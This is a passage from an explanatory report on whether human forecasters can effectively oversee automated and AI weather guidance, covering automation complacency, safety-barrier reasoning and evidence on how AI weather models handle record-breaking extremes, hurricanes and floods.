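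The evidence on accuracy is limited. Karstens and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2014 round which suggested that automated guidance could give better-calibrated probabilities and a smaller false-alarm area than forecasters did, but with worse verification scores overall. A later comparison found that automated storm paths detected severe weather about as often as official warnings did, but it included only paths containing or nearest to reported severe weather, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. Neither Karstens and colleagues nor James and colleagues report how often forecasters left a wrong automated object uncorrected, the figure that matters most for this view.

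### How far weather services have gone

NOAA's *Hazard Services* (2018) reports that by November 2018 developers had built the levels of automation, including the option to hand control back, into a version of the Weather Service's warning software. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (2025) reports that forecasters have since used automated probabilistic hazard information (PHI) in operations to follow storm trends and gain confidence. They use it as guidance, which fits the advisory view better than the supervisory one.

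Routine forecasting has moved closer to supervision, though forecasters still decide on warnings. Every four hours, the Weather Service's Albany office used to update its forecast for roughly the next 12 hours. According to *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026* (Main, 2026), it now does so only if the existing forecast is "significantly off-track", and forecasters will concentrate on explaining the range of possible outcomes. The service's director, Ken Graham, described a similar national shift to an operating model built around the needs of partners and communities, with "demand-based" staffing (Graham, 2026).

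Mukunda writes that weather services are starting to retire physics-based models but names no service that has done so, and NOAA's statements suggest that it is keeping its own. A spokesperson quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* called its AI models "an addition to our stable of weather models, not a replacement". Du, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)*, plan to extend NOAA's AI models to hurricanes and air quality, but also to combine them with physics-based models in larger ensembles and use machine learning inside the physics-based models. They mention one automated step closer to the public, the Weather Service's use of AI to help translate its products into other languages.

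### Whether a supervisor would be ready

The main objection is that people who rarely intervene may be unprepared when they have to. One reader who commented on Mass's article expected forecasters to become complacent and recognize a failing model too late. Another cited Air France 447, the airliner that crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. That reader also pointed out that Mass's figures covered temperature and precipitation but not hurricanes or tornadoes. This is a serious gap because an automated system can have the lower average error and still make the worst mistakes in an emergency.

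The Weather Company's forecasters couldn't always see the current version of the forecast they were supervising. In the survey reported by Rose and colleagues, one said that new model data could change the published forecast 20 to 30 minutes before the change appeared on a map. Another had heard that the system predicted winds of only 10–20 mph at Myrtle Beach as Tropical Storm Ana made landfall. The company had rejected full automation because it believed forecasters still added value in unusual or high-impact weather.

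Mass replies that forecasters would spend the time saved on severe weather, so they would get more practice where it matters most. Keeping forecasters in the loop does not guarantee their attention either. The reader who raised Air France 447 conceded that overworked forecasters sometimes repeat model output blindly, in which case the public waits longer for a forecast that nobody has really checked. Nath proposes automatic flags to alert experts when conditions are far outside a model's training data. These would direct a supervisor's attention, but they would miss failures in weather that looks familiar.

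The PHI experiments only partly support this reply. Forecasters took control when the automation visibly failed, but they were watching active storms in sessions of about two hours and knew they were there to test the software. A real supervisor might see weeks of good automated forecasts before one that needs correcting.

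## The view that human oversight is too weak to be the main safeguard

Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's Western Region, thought in 1977 that forecasters were already losing the habit of checking the computer's guidance. His paper from that year, *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, described forecasters who came to work, accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

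The third view starts from the fact that these forecasters were fully in the loop. Giving people the job of catching errors doesn't make them able to do it, or likely to try. A weather service therefore has to show that the tool works and that the whole arrangement around it, including the forecaster, works too.

### Snellman's evidence and remedy

Snellman was worried about guidance from Model Output Statistics (MOS), a set of equations that convert a physics-based model's output into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain. Some managers wanted forecasters to concentrate on the first few hours and let MOS supply the rest, much as Mass would propose four decades later. Forecasters also had little reason to disagree with MOS, because they usually drew criticism if they did so and were wrong, and seldom won praise if they were right.

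Snellman's long-run evidence was thin. The national center's 30-hour pressure forecasts improved rapidly after computer guidance arrived in 1958 but stopped improving after 1969. Snellman suspected this was partly because the guidance had stopped getting better and partly because forecasters had stopped adding to it. Chicago's forecasts got slightly worse for six years and then recovered, but he admitted that this proved little.

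The better data come from a program that the Western Region started in December 1975. It scored each office's rain forecasts against MOS and sent all the offices a weekly ranking. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. These were the results for nine offices by the end of March 1976:

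| Hours ahead | Forecasters | MOS | Improvement over MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 0.082 | 0.101 | 18.7% |
| 12–24 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 10.7% |
| 24–36 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 7.3% |

The forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking since 1972, and that winter it grew again. Snellman credited the ranking, which suggests that forecasters had skill they weren't using. But he had no unranked offices for comparison, and the set of stations had changed from earlier years, so the ranking may not explain the whole improvement.

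Seven offices also compared their airport forecasts with MOS during 1976. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, which is when it matters most to pilots, compared with 11% for MOS. MOS predicted such low cloud only about a third as often as it occurred. The Weather Service's official score was an average that gave managers almost no information about these dangerous cases, and it rated the two almost equal, at 67.3 and 66.6. Cloud was high or absent about 90% of the time, so always predicting that would have been right slightly more often than either the forecasters or MOS.

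Those figures are a point in the forecasters' favor, but even they missed about seven in ten of the low cloud bases.

Snellman's remedy was to have forecasters work on every part of the forecast out to five days. He wanted them to have local computers so they could run small-area models, look up the guidance's recent biases and see the values behind each MOS number. He compared leaving forecasters idle until a crisis to "asking an athlete to produce in pressure game situations without ever practicing".

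The same diagnosis now supports a different conclusion, partly because guidance has improved. In the western states, MOS rain forecasts were only 25% better than quoting the long-term average chance of rain, so a forecaster who looked for errors soon found some. When guidance is better, the same search finds errors less often. Snellman's remedy also works only while managers keep scoring, equipping and encouraging their staff, and a record that a forecaster reviewed a forecast doesn't show whether managers have done this. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control when the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to exercise it. Governments may be creating more of these arrangements, since keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government use of AI,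 according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this kind of oversight tends to fail. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over if something goes wrong. Her central irony is that the more advanced the automation, the more the plant may depend on that operator, because designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate.

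Taking over from a computer requires skill, which fades without use. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they build it by acting and seeing the results. Experienced operators who have spent a long time watching a computer may therefore have become inexperienced. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that those operators' successors would never acquire the same ability. Weather services that replace veterans with entry-level recruits have a similar problem.

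An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to intervene without warning has no time for this and must act on very little information. A forecaster over the loop who first looked at a storm because of an alert would be in that position, and a tornado might be only minutes away.

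Watching for rare faults is difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers respond by adding alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

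The main difficulty is that a plant's owners install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Forecasters face a similar problem when an AI model disagrees with all their other guidance, since the outlier may be right, as it was for Hurricane Isaias.

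Bainbridge thought automatic systems should "fail obviously", but their faults are often hard to see. An automatic controller can mask a developing problem by compensating for it until it is too large to control. A consensus forecast could also mask errors, since averaging turns one model's serious error into a small shift that nobody questions.

Unlike plant operators watching a quiet screen, forecasters making a warning decision are analyzing radar and choosing between storms. Bainbridge noted that operators do notice odd behavior in the readings they use for their own work, though they may miss it elsewhere. If the same holds for forecasters, they would be much more likely to catch a tool's mistake about a storm they are analyzing than about one the tool has ranked as harmless.

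Automation has improved a great deal since 1983, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained.

### Why a more reliable tool gets less attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how automation affects people's attention. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias, in their account, depends on similar processes. People who make omission errors may never have looked at the evidence that would have revealed the problem, while those who make commission errors may have looked at the contrary evidence but paid it too little attention.

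Under this explanation, even a diligent forecaster may stop checking a reliable tool. Suppose a forecaster has five minutes to review four storms. Each minute spent checking the tool's output for one storm leaves less time for the other three. The check is often worthwhile if the tool is wrong one time in ten, but if it is wrong one time in a hundred, the check will usually just confirm the output, and the forecaster will reasonably start to use that minute elsewhere. Nothing warns the forecaster that this has become dangerous until the tool fails.

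A more accurate tool may be safer overall even if forecasters check it less. If an old tool made 100 errors in 1,000 forecasts and forecasters caught 80% of them, 20 errors would remain. If a new tool made only 10 errors but forecasters caught just 20% of them because they checked less, 8 would remain. The danger is that managers will assume forecasters still catch 80%, expect 2 uncaught errors instead of 8, and approve the tool for a use where 8 is too many.

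Workload affects human oversight in complicated ways. Bainbridge cites one study in which people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. In another, people still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer added to their work and made overall performance worse. Automation also seems to help most in complex, busy conditions, so forecasters may be least able to check a tool when they most need its help.

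Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Adding a colleague may not help much either, since the bias affects teams too. These findings come from many kinds of task, so they show that experts are susceptible but not how often a forecaster would miss an error. Experiments with experts under time pressure address that question more directly.

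One remedy, similar to Snellman's, is to have the operator take back the automated task from time to time. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, this can prevent complacency. A weather office could have forecasters analyze some storms before seeing the tool's probabilities, although that would use up part of the time the tool was meant to save.

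*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that this conflict over time is fundamental because careful review takes the same time and attention that the organization bought the AI to save. The paper limits this criticism to general-purpose AI that takes over a person's analysis, and accepts that people can oversee narrow tools by judging whether the output makes sense in context. By that reasoning, a forecaster is more likely to be able to oversee a tool that gives a tornado probability than a language model that summarizes the whole situation.

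### Treating the forecaster as one barrier

Engineers in chemical and oil plants treat a person responding to an emergency as one barrier among several, and estimate how often that barrier will fail. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says they typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them, may be able to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred, but no better.

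A company has to prove more when it relies more on the operator to reduce risk. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if an alarm and the operator's response are relied on to reduce risk more than tenfold, together they count as a safety system and must meet the engineering standard for one. For such alarms, HSE recommends industry guidance that calls for a simple written response to each alarm, training in that response, and checks that operators' workload and performance match what the company claims.

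Some people in the field would rely on operators even less. A former HSE inspector writes in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* that safety from major hazards must not depend on a person responding to an alarm. The consultancy paper *LOPA and Human Factors* counts a barrier only if it is independent of the other barriers and of whatever caused the problem, can stop the accident, is maintained, and is tested to confirm its failure rate. Human error rates are hard to measure, so some companies don't count operators as a barrier at all. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017) instead describes how plants can collect data to measure operators' failure rates directly.

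For a weather warning, the calculation would look like this:

$$P(\text{uncaught error}) = p_t \times p_f \times p_c$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the tool makes a dangerous error, $p_f$ is the probability that the forecaster misses it, and $p_c$ is the probability that a further check misses it after both have failed. If the tool errs once in 100 cases, the forecaster misses one error in ten, and the further check misses one in five, then one case in 5,000 ends in an uncaught error. But the storms that the tool gets wrong may also be hard for people to read. If the forecaster misses half of those errors, the figure rises to one in 1,000. A further check therefore adds little protection if it tends to fail in the same cases, as a second algorithm that uses the same faulty radar data would.

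Weather services cannot directly apply the one-in-ten figure, because it is a planning assumption for operators who get an alarm and have a prescribed response, and a wrong forecast usually comes with no alarm. Even with alarms, inspections often find operators who misunderstand what an alarm means or are unsure what to do about it, as regulators reported in March 2026 at EEMUA, a British industry association.

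A weather service would therefore have to test its own forecasters, for example by putting known errors into replayed storms and counting how many they catch before the deadline. Replays are better for this than live operations, because Bainbridge warned that deliberately making a working system fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection to exercise independent judgment. National Weather Service forecasters have the authority, since only they can issue warnings, and most have the expertise. They are much less likely to have enough time during a tornado outbreak. Their protection is also uncertain if Snellman's complaint still holds and a forecaster who overrules the guidance risks more blame than one who follows it.

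Some oversight can happen outside the emergency. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others look for problems across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Someone reviewing a month of tornado probabilities could discover that a tool underrates a certain kind of storm, which a forecaster who saw only one such storm might never notice. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that people can introduce errors, so a fair test has to count both the errors forecasters catch and the correct forecasts they make worse.

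Further barriers could include an automatic comparison of a tool's output with that of a physics-based model, or a rule against using the tool in conditions where nobody has tested it. Safety cases, which set out the argument and evidence that a whole system is safe enough, are one way to combine these measures.

### Whether this undervalues expertise

The main objection is that counting a forecaster as an unreliable component overlooks what forecasters are good at. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), published on safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, criticizes the habit of treating variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that this variation is indispensable, because training, procedures and automation would rarely work unless people adapted them to the situation. Bainbridge similarly argues that written procedures cannot cover every possibility,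 so companies train operators to follow instructions and then count on them to supply the intelligence.

This is a good reason to keep experts involved, and the barrier approach can accommodate it because measurement can reveal expertise as well as its limits. Snellman's best defense of forecasters was a set of scores showing that they predicted low cloud much better than MOS did. Without that comparison, managers could have concluded from the official score that forecasters added nothing.

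The objection is stronger against crude measurements, such as tests built around known errors. These tests show whether forecasters catch the failures that the designers anticipated, but much of an expert's value may lie in handling failures that nobody designing the test thought of. A forecaster who phones a spotter because the radar looks odd might earn no credit. Replays of real cases, with no planted errors and no prescribed response, would measure more of this skill, but they are harder to score.

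Rare events are also a problem for anyone who wants to rely mainly on the tool. The storms that matter most are uncommon, so experts get little practice with them and developers have few examples for training and testing an AI model.

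## Does AI guidance hold up in the rare events that cause emergencies?

AI weather models now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores, but those averages barely reflect the rare days that cause emergencies. On those days, the newest AI models predict extreme heat and hurricane paths well, but they still tend to underestimate hurricanes' peak winds. The evidence on extreme rain is mixed.

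### How a good average can hide a missed flood

AI models learn mostly from unremarkable past weather. Tropical cyclones, for example, occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). A model can get cyclones badly wrong and still have a low average error.

The usual way of measuring error makes this worse. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls on one of five neighboring grid squares, and a town floods if it gets more than 60 mm. The table compares three forecasts by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

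| Rain in mm | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | |
| Sharp forecast, one square off | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Smooth forecast | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No rain at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The sharp forecast is the only one that would alert anyone to a flood, but it gets the worst score because it puts the rain in the wrong place. That mistake is counted twice, once for predicting rain where none fell and once for missing the rain where it did fall. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

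Many AI models also learn to produce the smooth forecast. If the storm is equally likely to hit any of the five squares, forecasting 20 mm everywhere minimizes the expected squared error, so a model trained to minimize squared error will tend towards that forecast. An ensemble can avoid this problem. Five forecasts that each put 100 mm in a different square would give every town a 20% chance of flooding, which is much more useful to a forecaster than a forecast of 20 mm everywhere.

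In a comparison of rainfall forecasts for Bangladesh, Google DeepMind's GraphCast had the lowest root-mean-square error one to three days ahead. But for extreme rain, it had a lower critical success index and more false alarms than the European and American physics-based models (described in Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*).

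Coarse grids also understate local extremes. Many global AI models use grid squares of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km from north to south. If 100 mm of rain falls on a tenth of a square and the rest stays dry, the correct value for that square is the average, 10 mm. Physics-based global models have this problem too, though some use finer grids.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather is a harder test for AI models than an ordinary extreme because the models' training data contain no such value for that place and time of year. The models have to extrapolate beyond the range of that data, which neural networks often do badly. Physics-based models also make errors, but their equations are the same whether or not the weather breaks a record.

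In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published the first systematic global test of whether AI weather forecasts hold up in rare events. Their paper, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*), compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. They also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

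They defined records separately for each grid square and calendar month, using the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017. If the hottest June value in a square was 34°C, then 36°C in June 2020 counted as a heat record with a margin of 2°C. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of squares and on several days, so these records are not separate events.

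GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times across all the weather of 2020, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time up to ten days, and the pattern was the same in 2018. The gap was widest at short lead times, when forecasters decide on warnings, and narrowed beyond five days.

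The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues say the models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. With a hard cap, a forecast would be 1°C too low when a heat record was broken by 1°C and 5°C too low when it was broken by 5°C. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

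The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Agreement among three of them on a high of 38°C would therefore give a forecaster less reassurance than agreement among three independent forecasts.

Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who wasn't involved, pointed out that the three AI models belong to an "older generation". Each produces a single forecast, so all three are prone to the smoothing described above. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ECMWF's AI models or newer AI ensembles such as Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2. They also didn't test rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable in some regions.

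### Misses and false alarms

If models are scored only on days when a record fell, a model that predicted a record every day would do well, because its false alarms would not be counted. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also ran checks that counted false alarms, and HRES still came out ahead. However, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Zhang co-wrote, found that the ranking depends heavily on which score is used.

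They applied the same definition of a record to forecasts for 2022 made one to ten days ahead, and added Aurora, a newer model from Microsoft. The first two columns of figures below come from their miss and false alarm rates, and the critical success index is calculated from those.

| Record | Model | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES (physics-based) | 53% | 65% | 0.27 |
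| Heat | GraphCast | 30% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Heat | Aurora | 27% | 29% | 0.24 |
| Cold | HRES (physics-based) | 51% | 46% | 0.36 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 30% | 37% | 0.26 |
| Cold | Aurora | 35% | 22% | 0.32 |
| Wind | HRES (physics-based) | 38% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 9% | 68% | 0.07 |
| Wind | Aurora | 10% | 36% | 0.09 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora, but roughly two in three of HRES's heat-record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora was right about 70% of the time when it forecast a heat record, so a forecaster could take such a forecast seriously but would have little reason to feel reassured without one. The AI models missed around nine in ten wind records, which is too many for a warning service under any reasonable weighting of misses and false alarms.

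Biegert and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's were the least informative. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration. This is fairly good news for forecasters, because a weather service can correct a model that consistently underestimates extremes, for instance by treating a forecast just short of a record as a sign that the record may be broken.

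### What the newer ensembles change

In *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, Dumé (2026) reports that Zhang's team suspected AI ensembles would also struggle to extrapolate. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that these ensembles do much better than the older models, at least for temperature.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 of the physics-based ensemble's forecasts, while 9–17% were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above the whole physics-based ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while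 the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it.

Some of that advantage disappears when the physics-based ensemble is statistically corrected, as weather services routinely do. The correction reduced the share of records above every physics-based forecast to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2, though the AI ensembles still scored better overall. Thermometer readings were harder to predict than grid averages. At weather stations, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, against 62–63% for the uncorrected physics-based one. A forecaster who treated the hottest AI forecast as the worst case would have underestimated about half of those records.

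*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using a score that counts both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. At ten days, their lead was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind records two days ahead, three scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

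A better score did not always mean a better forecast when a record fell. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from days when no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. On days when a record did fall, its error was 3% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Reducing false alarms doesn't help on the day of a heatwave, but it is valuable because people stop responding to warnings that don't come true.

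There is also some doubt about which heat records were actually broken. Wessel and colleagues counted heat records for 2022 in two standard reconstructions of the weather, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. ERA5 had 622,799 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. AI models tend to score best against the data they were trained on, and in both studies some rankings changed when the researchers switched datasets. Station readings are a more independent check, and when scored against them, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 7–19% on forecasts of whether a heat record would be broken.

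These results make it hard to argue that AI models in general cannot forecast beyond past records. But each study covers only one year. Van Velthoven and colleagues also used grid squares of 1.5 degrees, about 170 km from north to south, which are far too coarse to capture gusts or local peaks.

### Learning from storms in other places

A record high in one place may be an ordinary temperature elsewhere, so a model's global training data may include similar temperatures. Researchers at the University of Chicago have studied whether AI models can apply what they learn in one region to another.

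In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether the AI model FourCastNet could forecast gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. They trained one version on data without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three steps on the hurricane wind scale. That version could not forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones.

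Other versions of the model were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They could still forecast strong storms in that basin, though Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues say they did so less well than the model trained on all the data. Removing storms on purpose gives much clearer evidence than waiting for a record-breaking storm, and some researchers propose withholding famous events from training to use them as tests.

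*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km across. The highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm. FuXi got the timing and location about right, but its peak stayed below the training maximum of 33 mm.

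Sun and colleagues think GraphCast learned from similar storms elsewhere, a process they call translocation. The training data included many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They also showed that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai drew on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This evidence supports their explanation, but proving it would have required retraining GraphCast without those other storms, which was too expensive.

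GraphCast did much worse on storms that were extreme for the whole hemisphere. For example, it underestimated the peak of a Florida storm in December 2023 that brought 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an event is unprecedented only in its region or in all of the model's training data. AI may be safer to use for a storm that is unprecedented in Dubai than for one slightly stronger than any on record anywhere.

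### Hurricane Melissa and the problem of wind speed

AI models picked up the track and intensity of Hurricane Melissa early, before it hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm on 28 October 2025. AI guidance can therefore give forecasters useful notice of even the most violent storms, but the wider evidence from 2025 is less encouraging for intensity forecasts than for track forecasts.

Chalumeau and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms of hurricane strength around the world that year. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But both AI ensembles tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.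 FGN and GenCast are general weather models, so the results may not apply to Google DeepMind's specialized hurricane model.

The likely cause of this bias is the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and a model trained to reproduce it will learn to do the same. Developers trained FGN and GenCast further on ECMWF's operational analysis, which has stronger winds, but this did not remove the bias.

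ECMWF's own AI model had the same weakness. During the 2025 hurricane season, it predicted tracks well but had no skill at predicting intensity, so forecasters could not have used it to judge whether a hurricane was about to intensify rapidly, which means a rise of at least 30 knots in maximum winds within 24 hours. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026, so forecasters have had only part of one season to see how well it works.

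Good average track scores can also hide failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks more accurately than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but less accurately for rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A sudden turn can put a different stretch of coast in danger with little time left to evacuate.

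### The Texas floods

Early on 4 July 2025, flash floods along the Guadalupe River and elsewhere in central Texas killed more than 100 people. The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon and flash flood warnings during the night. It was harder to predict, early enough for people to leave, which river basin would get the heaviest rain and how much would fall.

Global AI models such as GraphCast are too coarse to pinpoint flash floods. GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps and gives one rainfall figure for each 0.25-degree square, but a flash flood can develop within an hour or two from a band of storms narrower than one square. Even a perfect forecast on that grid would average the heaviest rain with lighter rain nearby. It might show that a dangerous day was coming, but forecasters would still need radar, rain gauges and models of individual storms to decide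 where to warn.

Finer grids help AI models forecast extreme rain. Messori and colleagues cite a regional AI model with a 6-km grid that captured extreme rain from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, better than both ECMWF's physics-based model and the AI model's 31-km global parent model. But when researchers increased the resolution of FuXi's rain forecasts to 1 km over China, the forecasts beat HRES and still underestimated the most intense rain.

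### Which guidance to trust for which hazard

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes. They found AI models mostly better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, physics-based models generally better on intensity, and mixed results on extreme rain. They concluded that physics-based models keep the advantage for records, but their formal review left out preprints, including the October 2026 studies of AI ensembles. With those added, the evidence looks like this:

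| Hazard | Better guidance on current evidence | Effect of lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat and cold | AI ensembles, including for local records; older single-forecast AI models miss most records | The AI ensembles' lead is largest in the first few days and small for heat by day 10 |
| Extreme wind | Mixed among ensembles; HRES is well ahead of single-forecast AI models on records | Most AI ensembles lead at two days, but for winds far beyond the record only one of four still does at ten |
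| Cyclone track | AI models, except perhaps for sudden turns | AI models lead at most lead times |
| Cyclone intensity | Physics-based models in most comparisons | AI models underestimate winds most at short and intermediate lead times |
| Extreme rain | Depends on the region, the grid and the score | For flash floods hours ahead, global models of either kind are too coarse |

Even for a single hazard, which model is better can depend on how people will use the forecast. Messori and colleagues describe a study that estimated the economic value of extreme temperature and wind forecasts from HRES and ECMWF's AI model. HRES caught more events, which made it more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the damage. The AI model raised fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection was expensive. A city might therefore do better with HRES when deciding whether to open cooling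 centers, and with the AI model when deciding whether to shut down its port.

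## Do forecasters improve on the guidance they are given?

Forecasters still beat most of their guidance, but no longer all of it. In 2025 and 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks more accurately than National Hurricane Center forecasters at most lead times, even though the forecasters could see the model's output. The forecasters predicted intensity better than the model did. Forecasters also beat machine-learning models at predicting floods on rivers in California and Nevada.

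### When changing the guidance helps

Suppose guidance answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a river will flood, and is wrong with probability $e$. The forecaster corrects a share $d$ of its errors but also spoils a share $f$ of its right answers. The error rate after the forecaster's changes is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

This is lower than $e$ only if

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

In other words, the forecaster has to remove more errors than they add. Here are the results for a forecaster who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers:

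| Cases | Guidance alone | Errors removed | Errors added | After the forecaster's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($e$ = 0.05) | 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| Hard ($e$ = 0.4) | 40% | 20% | 3% | 23% |

The forecaster has the same ability in both rows but makes the easy cases worse, because the guidance is usually right there and the forecaster has more right answers to spoil. With these values of $d$ and $f$, the forecaster breaks even when the guidance is wrong about 9% of the time. Better guidance is harder to improve on. If it were wrong only 1% of the time, a forecaster who still corrected half of its errors would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200 to improve on it.

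Forecasters therefore benefit a lot from knowing when to leave the guidance alone. If four cases in five are easy, the guidance alone is wrong 12% of the time. Second-guessing every case lowers the error rate to 10.4%, while second-guessing only the hard cases lowers it to 8.6%.

For hurricane tracks, the size of each change also matters, because the error is a distance. Ten changes that each reduce the error by 5 miles don't make up for one that increases it by 60. The published scores are averages, so they show whether official forecasts beat a given model overall, but we can't work out from them how many of the forecasters' changes helped or did harm.

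### The older record on rain

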